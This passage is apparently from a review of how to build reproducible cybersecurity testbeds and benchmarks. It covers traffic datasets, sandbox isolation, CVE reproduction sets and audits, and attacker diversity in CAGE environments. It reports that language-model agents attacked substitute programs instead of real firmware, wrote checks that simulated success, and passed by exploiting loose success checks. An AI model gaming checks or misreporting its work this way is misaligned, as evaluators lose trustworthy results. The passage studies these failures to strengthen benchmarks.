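The researchers recorded four datasets from variations of the same scenario. They trained a neural network to classify flows as harmless or as one of four stages of the attack, using 26 measurements such as packet size and duration. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flows assigned to a class that belong to it, with recall (R), the share of flows in the class that the network labels correctly: F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where 1 is a perfect score.

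Classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.74 and 0.88. The table gives the results for the classifier trained on dataset A.

| Test dataset | Main feature | UDP share of flows | Malicious share of flows | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three hours, with frequent attacks | 20.3% | 9.2% | 0.88 |
| B | More realistic delays between actions | 17.9% | 1.5% | 0.82 |
| C | Five hours instead of three | 20.0% | 9.3% | 0.83 |
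| D | A flood of DNS queries | 90.5% | 1.1% | 0.27 |

The DNS queries used UDP, while most of the other traffic used TCP. The classifier did well on dataset B, where attacks were almost as rare as in D, so the rarity of attacks cannot explain why it did so badly on D. D was also learnable, since a classifier trained on it performed far better. Most likely, the original classifier had learned what normal traffic looked like in A and failed on D because the mix of traffic was different.

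About 216,000 of D's 238,000 flows were DNS queries, and only about 2,700 flows were malicious. If a classifier mistook 5 per cent of those queries for attacks, it would raise about 10,800 false alarms, or four for every malicious flow.

Hürten and colleagues tested a large change in traffic, a rise in UDP from 20 to 90 per cent, so their results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that even minor changes can make a detector fail. They also split each dataset at random into training and test flows, so both parts came from the same users and the same attack. The classifiers may therefore score below the reported 0.74 to 0.88 even on a new run of the same scenario.

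### What this means for simulated users

The flood in dataset D came from the users' web browsers, not an attacker. The browsers were trying to send usage data to an outside service, but the internal DNS server could not find its address, so they kept repeating the query. Real software can produce traffic that nobody wrote into the users' script, and a closed network can make that traffic abnormal.

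Testbed builders should therefore measure the traffic their simulated users produce before training anything on it. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing these users on real logs or statistical models of network activity, and including harmless but unusual activity that could confuse a defender. SOCBED takes some of its browsing patterns from published statistics on web use. The Thales result also suggests varying the mix of protocols during training and publishing that mix with the score.

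Runs can be repeatable despite this variety. In SOCBED, each simulated user combines a common seed with its own number, so the users behave differently from one another, but each makes the same sequence of choices when the experiment runs again.

### Keeping attacks inside the testbed

An emulated network runs real attack tools, so its designers must make sure nothing reaches systems outside it. The most reliable way is to give the machines no route to the internet. This also makes runs easier to repeat, because software updates and changing websites can otherwise alter the logs from one day to the next. SOCBED's users can visit copies of websites on an internal server. A local server that answered the browsers' requests might also have prevented the DNS flood in the Thales gym.

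Some experiments need files from outside the testbed. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a cyber-range builder that blocks any download the scenario's instructions have not declared in advance. Its passwords and other secrets are invented, so an agent that steals them cannot use them elsewhere.

Researchers should control the experiment through a channel separate from the network under test. In COHORT, the attack tool receives its instructions over a separate connection that the defender cannot block. This keeps the experiment under control and prevents the defender from appearing to stop the attack when it has only cut off the researchers' commands.

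Agents and attack tools should have only the privileges they need, especially in containers, where a fault in the shared kernel can affect the whole host. Frydman and colleagues report that a routine run exposed a known weakness that could let a program escape its container, and they consider isolation and human review essential for safe operation. Running the containers inside a virtual machine adds a second barrier. Read-only access to files, as in the 20-target suite, stops an agent from changing the material it is supposed to examine.

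Limits on time, memory and processor use protect the host from runaway programs and the results from interference between experiments. In NetSecBed's flood test, the target's memory use rose from about 76 to 90 per cent, and an attack like that could slow other experiments on the same computer. David and Gervais run only two experiments at once, stop each after 30 minutes and limit individual tool commands to five minutes. The published configuration should include these limits, since an agent may score higher because it had more time.

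### Shared facilities

Some experiments need more machines, or more unusual ones, than a research group can buy. DETERLab, which the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute opened in 2004, let outside researchers use its hardware over the internet. According to SPHERE, the project that replaces it, 389 research teams from 278 institutions used DETERLab. Its main drawback for reproducibility was that others could not run the testbed themselves. When Uetz and colleagues reviewed it in 2021, its code was not public and it did not run on ordinary computers.

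SPHERE is a joint project of the same institute, Northeastern University and the University of Utah, funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to SPHERE's *Latest News*, its fourth and last funded year began in October 2026. The facility is still under construction, but researchers can register as beta users and use the equipment that is ready. The full design includes 200 general-purpose computers, 400 smaller embedded ones, ten servers with graphics processors for machine learning, and 500 smart devices such as household appliances. It also has a separate portal for the committees that check the code and data behind conference papers, so reviewers can repeat an experiment on the same hardware as its authors.

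A shared facility may not isolate its users' experiments. SPHERE has three levels of network access. The standard level allows web and remote-login connections to the internet, the second allows wider access under automatic monitoring, and the third cuts the experiment off completely. *CISAF* (2025), a study of security risks in research computing, describes SPHERE's machines as able to reach the internet freely through a gateway. A team that plans to run live attacks there should therefore request the third level.

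Work on a shared facility is also harder to move elsewhere. *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (2026) describes a system that links physical testbeds in different places. Its developers say that releasing the source code would not let others repeat the full evaluation, which also depends on the equipment, the testbed owners' permission and private network connections. They offer to share code and cleaned-up configuration files on request, if the owners agree.

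## Assembling a set of vulnerabilities and checking that each is real

Designers of an emulated network install software with known vulnerabilities for the attacker to exploit. They must check that each vulnerability exists in the installed version and that the testbed can detect when an attack has exploited it. Mistakes here distort the defender's score. An attack script that only imitates a flaw will keep working after the defender installs the correct patch. If an attack fails unnoticed, a defender that did nothing looks effective, as the Swedish researchers discovered when their attack tool stopped working.

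### What one entry needs

A complete entry in a vulnerability set has five parts. The CVE identifier links the flaw to its description in the public catalogue. The vulnerable build is a copy of the software that contains the flaw, and the repaired build is the same software after the fix. The reference trigger is an input or script that sets off the flaw. To determine whether the flaw has been triggered, the success check looks for the behaviour in the CVE's description, such as a particular kind of crash or a change to protected data.

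In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) tested a simple example, CVE-2025-30223. Beego, a framework for building websites, could insert a visitor's text into a page without first making it safe for the browser. The trigger sends a piece of text, and the success check looks for the same text, unaltered, in the returned page. The check succeeds on the vulnerable build, version 2.3.5, and fails on the repaired build, version 2.3.6.

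The public catalogue supplies only some of these parts. Its entries exist mainly to tell administrators what to update. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* that these entries often lack the vulnerable code, the set-up instructions, a working exploit and any way to confirm success. In an earlier study they cite, 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory vulnerabilities in Linux, or about ten hours per vulnerability. Their own system, CVE-GENIE, uses a team of language-model agents and reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The agents also write the code that checks their success, so the low cost is useful only if those checks are sound.

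A build may not be vulnerable even if its version number is in the vulnerable range. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) had a correct trigger for a flaw in sudo, a Linux program for running commands as administrator. It failed on Debian 11 because Debian had already added the fix to its package, whose version number was still in the vulnerable range. The trigger worked once they compiled a vulnerable version from the original source code. They also could not reproduce a flaw in the download library libcurl in a Linux container. The flaw existed only in builds that use a component from Apple's operating systems, which the CVE summary did not mention. An entry should therefore record where the software came from and how to compile it, as well as its version number.

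### Where the flaws come from

Designers can plant flaws themselves, rebuild historical CVEs, or collect bugs automatically from projects that test their software continuously.

| | Planted flaws | Historical CVEs | Automatically collected bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low in small artificial programs, higher in real projects | High, with many languages and types of flaw | High, but mostly memory errors in C and C++ |
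| Labelling effort | Low, because the designer knows where the flaw is | Hours of expert work per entry | Low for the trigger, higher for matching it to a description and a patch |
| Exposure in training data | High for old public sets, low for new flaws | High, since descriptions, patches and often exploits are public | High for old bugs, lower for recent ones |

Small artificial programs tend to make the task too easy. *Juliet* is a public collection of short test programs with planted flaws, and *OpenAnt* (2026) cites a finding that language models' detection accuracy was on average 10.5 per cent higher on such sets than on real-world ones. The programs are simpler, and the models have probably also seen them in training, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects. To avoid both problems, *CyberForge* (2026) plants new flaws in existing C and C++ projects and runs a trigger to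 confirm each one. The unmodified project can then serve as the repaired build. *CyberForge* is intended for training agents, but a benchmark could use the same method.

The best-known source of automatically collected bugs is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until they fail. It had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. It keeps the input that caused each failure and records when that input stops working, so designers have a trigger for each bug and an approximate repair date. Other collections label all the code changed by a developer's patch as vulnerable. Ullah and colleagues warn that these labels are often wrong, because patches also change harmless code. They also cite a finding that half the labels in Devign, a widely used hand-labelled set, were wrong. Labels are more reliable when someone has run the program and seen the flaw.

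Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to test indirectly whether a model saw a flaw during training. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for two newer models. These tests could easily miss a moderate effect. In *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 reproduced 133 of 1,365 older flaws (9.7 per cent) and 8 of 142 newer ones (5.6 per cent). With so few newer flaws, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from zero to about eight percentage points.

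### Running the trigger on both builds

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. It identifies them by bug numbers such as arvo-12312 instead of CVE identifiers. For each bug, Wang and colleagues searched the project's changes from the day before OSS-Fuzz declared it fixed for the first change after which the triggering input no longer worked. They used the version before that change as the vulnerable build and the version after it as the repaired build. A language model then turned the developers' note on the change into a description of the flaw. The team dropped bugs with uninformative notes, near-duplicates, and any whose triggering input did not behave as expected on both builds.

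Both builds contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program with a detailed report when it misuses memory. An agent reads the description and the source code and writes its own trigger, p. The scoring rule is

pass(p) = V(p) × (1 − F(p))

where V(p) is 1 if p crashes the vulnerable build, F(p) is 1 if it crashes the repaired (fixed) build, and each is 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues treat a pass as proof that the agent reproduced the intended flaw, but this rule can reject correct triggers and accept wrong ones. If a patch closes only some of the paths to a flaw, a correct trigger may still crash the repaired build and be marked wrong. The agents' attempts produced 759 crashes on repaired builds. The team traced some of these to 18 incomplete patches and replaced the affected builds with later versions that fixed the flaw fully. If the two builds differ by more than one repair, a trigger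 for a different flaw can pass.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, looked for both problems in all 1,507 entries. They checked each entry's description, patch and two builds against its crash report and found inconsistencies in 338 entries (22.4 per cent). In 205 of these, a flaw that fits the description remains in the repaired build. In another 110, the description and patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

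Ding and Wu also reviewed one language-model agent's attempts at the whole set. Of its 1,286 passes, 89 came from a flaw other than the intended one, and 10 had too little evidence to identify the flaw. In one case, the entry concerned one part of HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, but the agent crashed another part that the repaired build also happened to fix. Counting only passes confirmed to come from the intended flaw lowers the agent's success rate from 85.3 to 78.8 per cent. Correcting the inconsistent entries would not have prevented all 89 wrong passes, because 39 came from entries in which Ding and Wu had found no inconsistency.

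The stricter score still rejects correct triggers that crash an incompletely repaired build, which could happen in 217 entries. The percentages are also approximate, because a language model made most of the judgements. Experts settled 107 disputed entries and checked a sample of the rest.

The repaired build must also work, because a program that hangs or fails to start produces no crash and can look repaired. The scoring in the run that Ding and Wu studied counts a timeout as a successful repair. *Vul4Py* (2026), which covers flaws in Python projects, is stricter. It admits an entry only if the exploit test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one, and the project's ordinary tests pass on both. Its developers also confirm by hand that the exploit test matches the reported flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of 344 flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel, runs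 each trigger several times on the vulnerable build and labels timeouts on the repaired build separately.

CyberGym-E2E extends CyberGym's approach to finding and repairing flaws. It has 920 entries from 139 projects. Shi and colleagues describe how many candidates each stage of construction removed:

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Find a single, clearly described patch | About 1,400, roughly half of the original pool |
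| Build both versions and confirm that the trigger works only on the vulnerable one | About 1,200 |
| Have a language-model agent find and run the developers' own tests | About 800 |
| Have an expert review the tests and what they cover | 615 |

The team later used the same process to expand the set to 920. Many of the programs originally ran on operating systems too old for current agents, so the team moved them to newer systems and confirmed again that each trigger worked only on the vulnerable version.

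An agent passes CyberGym-E2E if its trigger crashes the program, its patch stops that crash, and the developers' tests still pass. It does not have to find the flaw listed in the entry. An additional test, which does not count towards success, runs the reference trigger on the agent's patched program. For every model tested, fewer than half of the successful patches stopped the reference trigger, often because the agent had found and repaired another flaw. The pass criteria are reasonable for scoring bug-finding, but they would be a poor way to confirm that a particular vulnerability in a testbed works.

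### Checking what an attack achieved

A successful attack on a web application often causes no crash, so a benchmark has to look for other effects. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. All affect free, open-source web applications and score at least 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The team excluded flaws that depended on a particular platform or that it could not reproduce. For each remaining flaw, it built containers to run the application and wrote a reference exploit, which took 5 to 24 hours per CVE.

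A grading program runs alongside each application and checks for any of eight results, including an unresponsive website, a changed database and an unauthorised administrator login. An agent can reach these results by any route, so a success doesn't prove that it exploited the listed CVE.

Some of the original checks were also too loose. One group of attacks works by making a database pause, and the check looked for the pause command in the database's log, where it could appear without ever running. Other entries required the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting the server itself. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that success rates fell by up to 32.5 per cent after the first correction, which affected nine entries, and by up to 10 per cent after the second, which affected three. The published code also no longer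 contains the secrets that agents must steal, in case future models learn them in training.

The team noticed the second fault because a fairly weak model kept succeeding at a difficult task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends pilot runs to look for such surprises, and an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. Its checklist has separate requirements that only an agent with the right skill can complete the task and that the success check gives the right verdict. The server fault violated the first requirement, and the pause-command fault violated the second.

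Because of these corrections, a CVE-Bench score has to be read together with its version number. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.1.0 changed the rules again, replacing file upload with remote code execution as one of the results that count. The paper also lists a 90 per cent score from February 2026 on version 1.0, which had none of these corrections. Outsiders also have little means of checking the entries, since Chen found official solutions for only one of the 40 in the released files. When Chen ran an official solution, it did not satisfy the grading program.

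In *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent must build even the target itself. It receives only the CVE identifier of a flaw in the firmware (the built-in software) of a device such as a router or camera. It must then find the firmware, get the affected program running and trigger the flaw. The set has 30 CVEs, ten each of buffer overflows, command injections and authentication bypasses. Five models attempted each CVE three times, making 450 runs in total.

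In 204 of those runs (45.3 per cent), the agent wrote a substitute program with a similar flaw and attacked that instead. The results often looked convincing, with genuine crash messages and a coherent report. He and colleagues therefore divide the work into six phases and give credit for the last two, running the program and triggering the flaw, only if the agent used the real firmware. Only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and CVE earned nearly full marks for triggering the flaw.

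A language model does this scoring and must cite a file or log line for any credit it gives. He and colleagues acknowledge that its judgements can vary. They support its reliability with examples but do not report an error rate.

### A worked example: Chen's audit of 102 CVEs

Lotfi and colleagues used language models to write containers, attack scripts and success checks for 102 CVEs, and reported reproducing 71. They warned that a model could still "simulate" success and that a person might need to review its code. Chen ran all 102 cases in August 2026 to see how often success had been simulated. Before running them, Chen wrote down the behaviour to expect from each attack, based on descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database.

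Chen says that Lotfi and colleagues never checked for this behaviour, citing a column in their results that has crosses for nearly every success. This appears to be a misreading, because the column records only whether a person checked the behaviour by hand, and the paper describes automatic tests for it. The audit addresses whether those tests worked.

Chen looks for four kinds of evidence, each of which rules out a different mistake:

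1. The run produces a signal, such as a crash or a message announcing success.
2. The signal matches the behaviour that the CVE describes.
3. The signal disappears when the script sends harmless input. This rules out a check that always announces success.
4. The signal disappears on the patched build. This rules out a trigger that would affect any version.

A script can produce the failure a CVE describes without triggering the vulnerability. CVE-2020-1967, for a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, describes a crash, and the script for it produced one. But the script also crashed the official fixed version, because instead of triggering the flaw, it misused one of the library's functions in a way that would crash any version.

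### Following the numbers

Different tests in the audit cover different numbers of cases, so the results do not form a single series of percentages.

| Test | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script names the same CVE as its folder | 102 cases | 58 name a different CVE |
| The run produces a signal | 87 runs | 34 do |
| The signal matches the CVE's description | 34 signals | 23 do |
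| The signal disappears on harmless input | 19 signals | 9 do, 7 do not, 3 have no verdict |
| The signal disappears on the patched build | 30 cases with a verdict | 10 do, 20 do not |
| The case passes every test | 34 signals | 2 do |

Chen found that some scripts containing the wrong identifier also test the wrong flaw, so these mismatches are not just harmless typing errors. For example, the folder for CVE-2023-25668, which Lotfi and colleagues present as their complete example, contains a trigger for CVE-2023-25676. Chen does not report how many of the 58 mismatches are this serious.

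Of the 87 runs, 82 used cases that were not in Chen's 20-case pilot, and five repeated pilot cases. The 53 runs without a signal provide little evidence about whether the flaws are real, because most failures in the pilot came from old operating-system packages that were no longer available, code that would not compile, or other defects in the released files. Three of the ten pilot cases that Lotfi and colleagues had listed as successes produced a signal without repairs. So did three of the nine pilot cases that they had listed as failures and that Chen could run normally.

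Chen attempted the patched-version test on 33 cases but could not build the patched software for three. Of the 30 cases with a verdict, 26 came from the 34 signals and four came only from the pilot. All four pilot cases still produced a signal on the patched build, so excluding them changes the result from 10 of 30 to 10 of 26.

Only five of the 10 cases that passed the patched-version test also matched the CVE's description. Two of those five gave the same signal on harmless input, and for one there was no meaningful harmless input to try. The remaining two, the Beego flaw and CVE-2021-42576 (a flaw in a library that cleans web pages), passed every check.

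Some of the other 32 signals may also be real reproductions. In Chen's case-by-case results, seven of them matched the description and failed no test, but for each, at least one test was missing, impossible or not applicable. The number of real reproductions among the 34 signals is therefore between two and nine.

### How reliable the success checks were

Chen used the 30 verdicts from the patched versions to evaluate the success checks that came with the scripts. A signal counted as genuine if it disappeared on the patched build.

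| | Signal disappears on the patched build | Signal remains on the patched build |
|---|---|---|
| Check announces success | 6 | 11 |
| Check does not announce success | 4 | 9 |

The checks flagged 6 of the 10 genuine signals, a sensitivity of 60 per cent, and correctly left 9 of the 20 false signals unflagged, a specificity of 45 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 31 to 83 per cent for sensitivity and from 26 to 66 per cent for specificity.

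The checks reported success for 60 per cent of the genuine signals and 55 per cent of the false ones, so in this sample a reported success did almost nothing to distinguish the two. The sample somewhat understates the checks' accuracy because it includes only cases that had already produced some signal, and leaves out runs in which nothing happened and the check correctly reported that.

Chen describes three kinds of failure. Some scripts imitate the flaw by forcing a crash directly, as the OpenSSL script did, and a few are described as imitations in their own comments. In other cases, the check counts normal behaviour as an attack, such as a deliberate shutdown or an error that the program handles correctly. The third kind is a real attack that the check misses. The attack using Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library, ran successfully, but the check was waiting for a file that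 nothing had created.

The patched-version test catches the first kind of failure and often the second. It cannot catch the third, because the check detects nothing even on the vulnerable build. Designers can find that fault by running the reference trigger on the vulnerable build and confirming its effect in another way, such as with a sanitizer report or by inspecting the contents of the database.

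### Limits of the audit

All 102 cases come from one project that generated its scripts automatically, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Error rates may be very different for sets that experts built by hand or for scripts from newer models. The other half of Chen's audit reran the released software of 18 papers and did not test vulnerabilities in this way.

Chen worked alone, and a second reviewer might disagree about which signals match a CVE's description. Chen accepted 15 of the 23 matches after reading the script's own success check and judging that its logic fitted the CVE. The true number of failures may also be lower than the 20 reported. Some of them are cases in which Chen tried to install a fix from package sources that no longer carried it, and a genuine trigger would still work on those unpatched builds.

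Chen fixed the statistical plan in advance, but the plan requires cases from several papers, and so far only this paper has gone through the full procedure. Chen therefore calls the results exploratory. Fifteen of the 34 signals were never tested on harmless input, and five were never tested on a patched version.

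## Choosing the attackers and the held-out scenarios

A vulnerability affects a defender's score only if an attacker exploits it, so the choice of attacker largely determines what a benchmark measures. A defender trained against a single attacker may have learned that attacker's patterns of attack instead of how to defend the network. To test for this, designers need several attackers that other groups can rerun, and they need to keep some attackers and networks out of training.

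### Types of attacker

| Attacker | Repeatability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed script | High, because the code and a seed fix its random choices | One strategy |
| Random mixture of scripts | High, if designers publish the scripts, their proportions and the seeds | One strategy per script |
| Learned opponent | Moderate, because others need the trained model and retraining gives a different attacker | Can find weaknesses that nobody wrote into a script |
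| Language model | Low if it chooses each action during the episode, high if it writes a program that designers then release | Can draw on general knowledge of attacks and change its plan |

Even a fixed script needs checking, because its attacks may never succeed. Jankowski ran three scripted attackers in NetForge RL against the same rule-based defender. One acted at random and another tried exploits without scanning first. Both compromised almost no machines, because the simulator requires a scan before an exploit can work. The third scanned first, compromised 2.3 machines on average and cut service availability to 90.4 per cent.

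A learned attacker adapts to the defender it trains against. Wolk and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which defenders did well against static attackers but worse against an attacker that used reinforcement learning. Attacker and defender can also train against each other (self-play), although in one of those studies it was hard to reach a good defence this way. NetForge RL rates the policies in its self-play tournament on the Elo scale used in chess. An Elo rating depends on the opponents, so another group needs all the trained models to reproduce it.

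Attackers based on language models are slower, and their runs are harder to repeat. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, tested models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as attackers in CAGE 4. Working alone, the models could not sustain an attack through several stages, though stronger models might. In their own attacker, a language model sets a goal every few steps and a learned controller picks the individual actions. They also cite a test in which defenders based on language models took about 104 times as long to make decisions as learned ones, a serious delay over hundreds of 500-step episodes.

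*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant et al., 2026) largely avoids this problem by having a language model write a complete plan before each episode, based on a summary of earlier ones. A second model turns the plan into a Python program, which is not allowed to read hidden information such as which services are decoys. The program attacks the defender, and the result helps to train the planning model. These programs worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628 per cent on average compared with the default script. Other groups can rerun the saved programs as ordinary scripts.

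An attacker that is strong in one testbed may be weak in another. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compares learned attackers with language-model attackers in CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel, across 18 configurations, and finds that their ranking reverses between the two simulators. In a Cyberwheel network of 1,010 hosts, the learned attackers broke into machines but rarely gained full control of them. In CAGE 4, the language models gained full control but rarely went on to disrupt anything.

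### What a single script hides

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security. They judged that 36 dealt with changing conditions only partly or not at all. The most common reason was an assumption that other actors, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour.

To show the effect, they trained defenders in MiniCAGE against the direct attacker B-line, the slower Meander, or a mixture of the two. They then tested every defender against all three. The table gives average scores with 95 per cent intervals.

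| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained against B-line scored −19.0 against that attacker but lost more than five times as many points against Meander, a difference that readers could not have seen from the first score alone.

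Compared with training against B-line alone, mixed training gained 24.9 points against Meander but lost 21.2 against B-line, so the two defenders almost tie on the mixed test, at −60.2 and −61.4. McFadden and colleagues conclude that the mixture-trained defender outperforms the others on the mixed test, but the intervals overlap too much to support this. It does score better than each specialist against the attacker that the specialist was not trained against. However, its worst average, −79.2, is no better than that of the defender trained against Meander, −79.0.

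One likely reason is that a single policy has to compromise between two attackers that call for different responses. But the compromise need not reduce performance this much. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) trained a defender on an even mixture of the same two attackers in the original CAGE 2. After 10 million steps, it scored −14.09 against B-line and −16.94 against Meander in 100-step episodes. MiniCAGE has different observations and actions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that longer training or a different neural network could make mixed training work much better.

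Neither experiment shows how a mixture-trained defender handles an attacker outside the mixture.

### Small changes to a familiar attacker

In 2022, Wolk and colleagues tested their CAGE 2 defenders against a slightly altered version of the Meander attacker. The original never attacks a machine that it has already exploited, even if the defender has since evicted the attacker. The altered version, RandomMeander, can attack any known machine. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, but it also returns to machines it has lost. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Multi-Ensemble, the competition's runner-up, chooses actions by a vote among 37 trained models.

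| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 | +178.43 | +18.3 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −57.89 | −42.08 | +15.81 | +27.3 |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 | −14.72 | −64.5 |
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 | −7.38 | −37.9 |

RandomMeander is the weaker attacker on an undefended network, yet five of the six learned defenders did worse against it. The damage an attacker does without a defender present is therefore a poor guide to how well a trained defender will do against it.

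The percentages in the table are misleading because they divide the change by the original score, which is close to zero for a good defender. Multi-Ensemble lost only 7.38 points, a fall of 37.9 per cent, and still had the best score of the four. Hierarchical PPO improved by 27.3 per cent but remained the worst of the learned defenders.

The same problem affects a much larger effect reported by King and colleagues. They made "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander that skip each turn with 50 per cent probability but otherwise behave as before. In the worst case, this cut the score of Cardiff University's winning CAGE 2 entry by 1,982 per cent. Cardiff's defender contains two expert policies, one for each attacker, and a rule for choosing between them. When Meander slowed down, the rule selected the B-line expert.

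A fall of 1,982 per cent means that the loss became about 21 times as large. Cardiff's average against the normal Meander was −5.64 in 30-step episodes and −16.60 in 100-step episodes, so the loss would have grown to roughly 117 or 346 points. Either would be a real failure, but the percentage is hard to compare across defenders. The 100-step fall of about 329 points would be only 568 per cent for a defender that started at −57.89. A defender with a worse starting score can therefore look more robust. An average of percentages, such as the 628 per cent in *Trident*, has the same problem, so benchmarks should publish the scores before and after the change.

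King and colleagues' own defender, which uses one policy for both attackers, lost about half as much against the sleepy B-line as against the normal one. It did about as well against the sleepy Meander as against the normal one, or slightly better. The experiment exposes a specific weakness in Cardiff's rule for recognising attackers, which other learned defenders may not have.

### A harsher attacker in CAGE 4

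The standard CAGE 4 attacker is also a script. For each machine, it records whether it has only found it, has scanned it, has user access or has root access, and whether it has searched the rest of that machine's subnet. At each decision, it picks a machine at random, then draws an action using the probabilities set for that machine's state.

Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher version called Wrecker, which has the same actions but different probabilities in six of the eight rows. For example, on a machine where the attacker has user access and has not yet searched the subnet, the chance of trying for root access rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Once it has root access there, the chance of searching for more machines falls from 50 to 5 per cent, and the attacker nearly always disrupts or degrades services instead. They also changed how the attacker picks its next machine, placing 64 per cent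 of the weight on machines where it already has root access.

They tested the KEEP defender against intermediate versions as well, using the same 100 environment seeds each time.

| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187.32 |
| New rows, random choice of machine | −316.62 |
| New rows, 4% of weight on captured machines | −325.11 |
| New rows, 16% | −539.17 |
| New rows, 32% | −773.08 |
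| New rows, 48% | −928.16 |
| New rows, 64% (Wrecker) | −1,115.65 |

KEEP lost 129 points from the new rows alone and another 799 from the preference for captured machines. The two changes reinforce each other, because returning to a captured machine does the most damage when the attacker then disrupts it. The standard attacker spends much of its time elsewhere, so a defender that leaves a machine under its control for a while loses few points, but loses many more for the same delay against Wrecker.

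H-MARL Expert, the other leading CAGE 4 defender with a public trained model, scored −842.76 against the new attacker, down from −136.43. It still scored higher than KEEP, so in this case the new attacker did not change their ranking.

A better defence against Wrecker is possible, at least with more information. Rice and colleagues' figures imply a score of about −275 for a simple rule that can see which machines the attacker controls and restores them. They also continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, but this helped much less, with average gains of between 26 and 109 points.

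Rice and colleagues set Wrecker's probabilities by hand. They did not search for the most damaging values or model a real attacker. The results with Wrecker therefore show how strongly a CAGE 4 score depends on the attacker's habits, but not what a real intruder would do or how badly KEEP could perform at worst.

Adding more attackers does not necessarily make a test harder. KEEP also faced eight scripted attackers from the *Trident* framework and scored between −98.52 and −205.66. Seven of the eight did less damage than the standard attacker. A benchmark that added only these eight would appear to cover far more strategies but would miss the weakness that Wrecker exposes. Most published rankings do not include even these attackers. Rice and colleagues found that the competition leaderboard and both 2026 papers that rank new defenders against older ones use only the standard attacker.

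### Changing the network

Defenders can also depend too closely on the network they trained on. Wolk and colleagues tested their defenders on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. The first swapped the names of four user machines, which changed the routes between machines and the operating system the defender expected on each. The second swapped the names of two enterprise servers, and the third added routes from the user machines to the enterprise servers. The table gives total scores over both attackers and all three episode lengths.

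| Defender | Original network | User machines exchanged | Servers exchanged | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.14 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.91 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.44 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

Multi-Ensemble was the best of the team's six defenders on the original network. Tuned PPO was best when the user machines were exchanged, and Transfer Learning was best when the servers were exchanged. Testing only on the original network would have ranked Multi-Ensemble first, even though it handled these changes badly.

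The defenders failed because each bit of their observation always refers to the same named machine, and they had learned which decoys suit each one. A decoy for one operating system does not work on another. The extra routes did the least damage of the changes, and Wolk and colleagues consider them the most realistic, since real defenders usually know what their machines run but may not know every path between them.

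King and colleagues went further and shuffled the order of every machine in the network. One version of their defender expects the machines in a fixed order, and its total score fell from −57.30 to −1,950.72, close to the −1,999.41 of a defender that acts at random. This version had coped well with the sleepy attackers, so success against new attackers does not imply success on new networks. Two other versions treat the network as a graph and ignore the order of the machines, and their scores changed by less than 2 per cent. Both still struggled when the researchers added eight user machines, which nearly doubled the number of places to attack.

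### Splitting networks, attackers and seeds

These experiments all test defenders under conditions that they did not meet in training. King and colleagues describe the general aim in terms of contexts, where a context is one setting of the conditions that can vary, such as the layout of the network. Designers divide the contexts into a training set and a test set with nothing in common. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

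J(π) = average total reward of π over the contexts in the test set

while learning only from the training set.

NetForge RL makes a simple split by seed. Each seed determines a network's subnets, operating systems, vulnerabilities and passwords. In evaluation mode, the software draws from a separate pool of seeds that Jankowski keeps out of training. A fixed list of 20 seeds lets different groups report results on the same networks. The software can also report the difference between training and held-out scores. Three difficulty levels vary the size of the network, the delay before alerts arrive and how often machines join or change address. Teams that set their own training seeds should publish them so that others can confirm that none are in the held-out pool.

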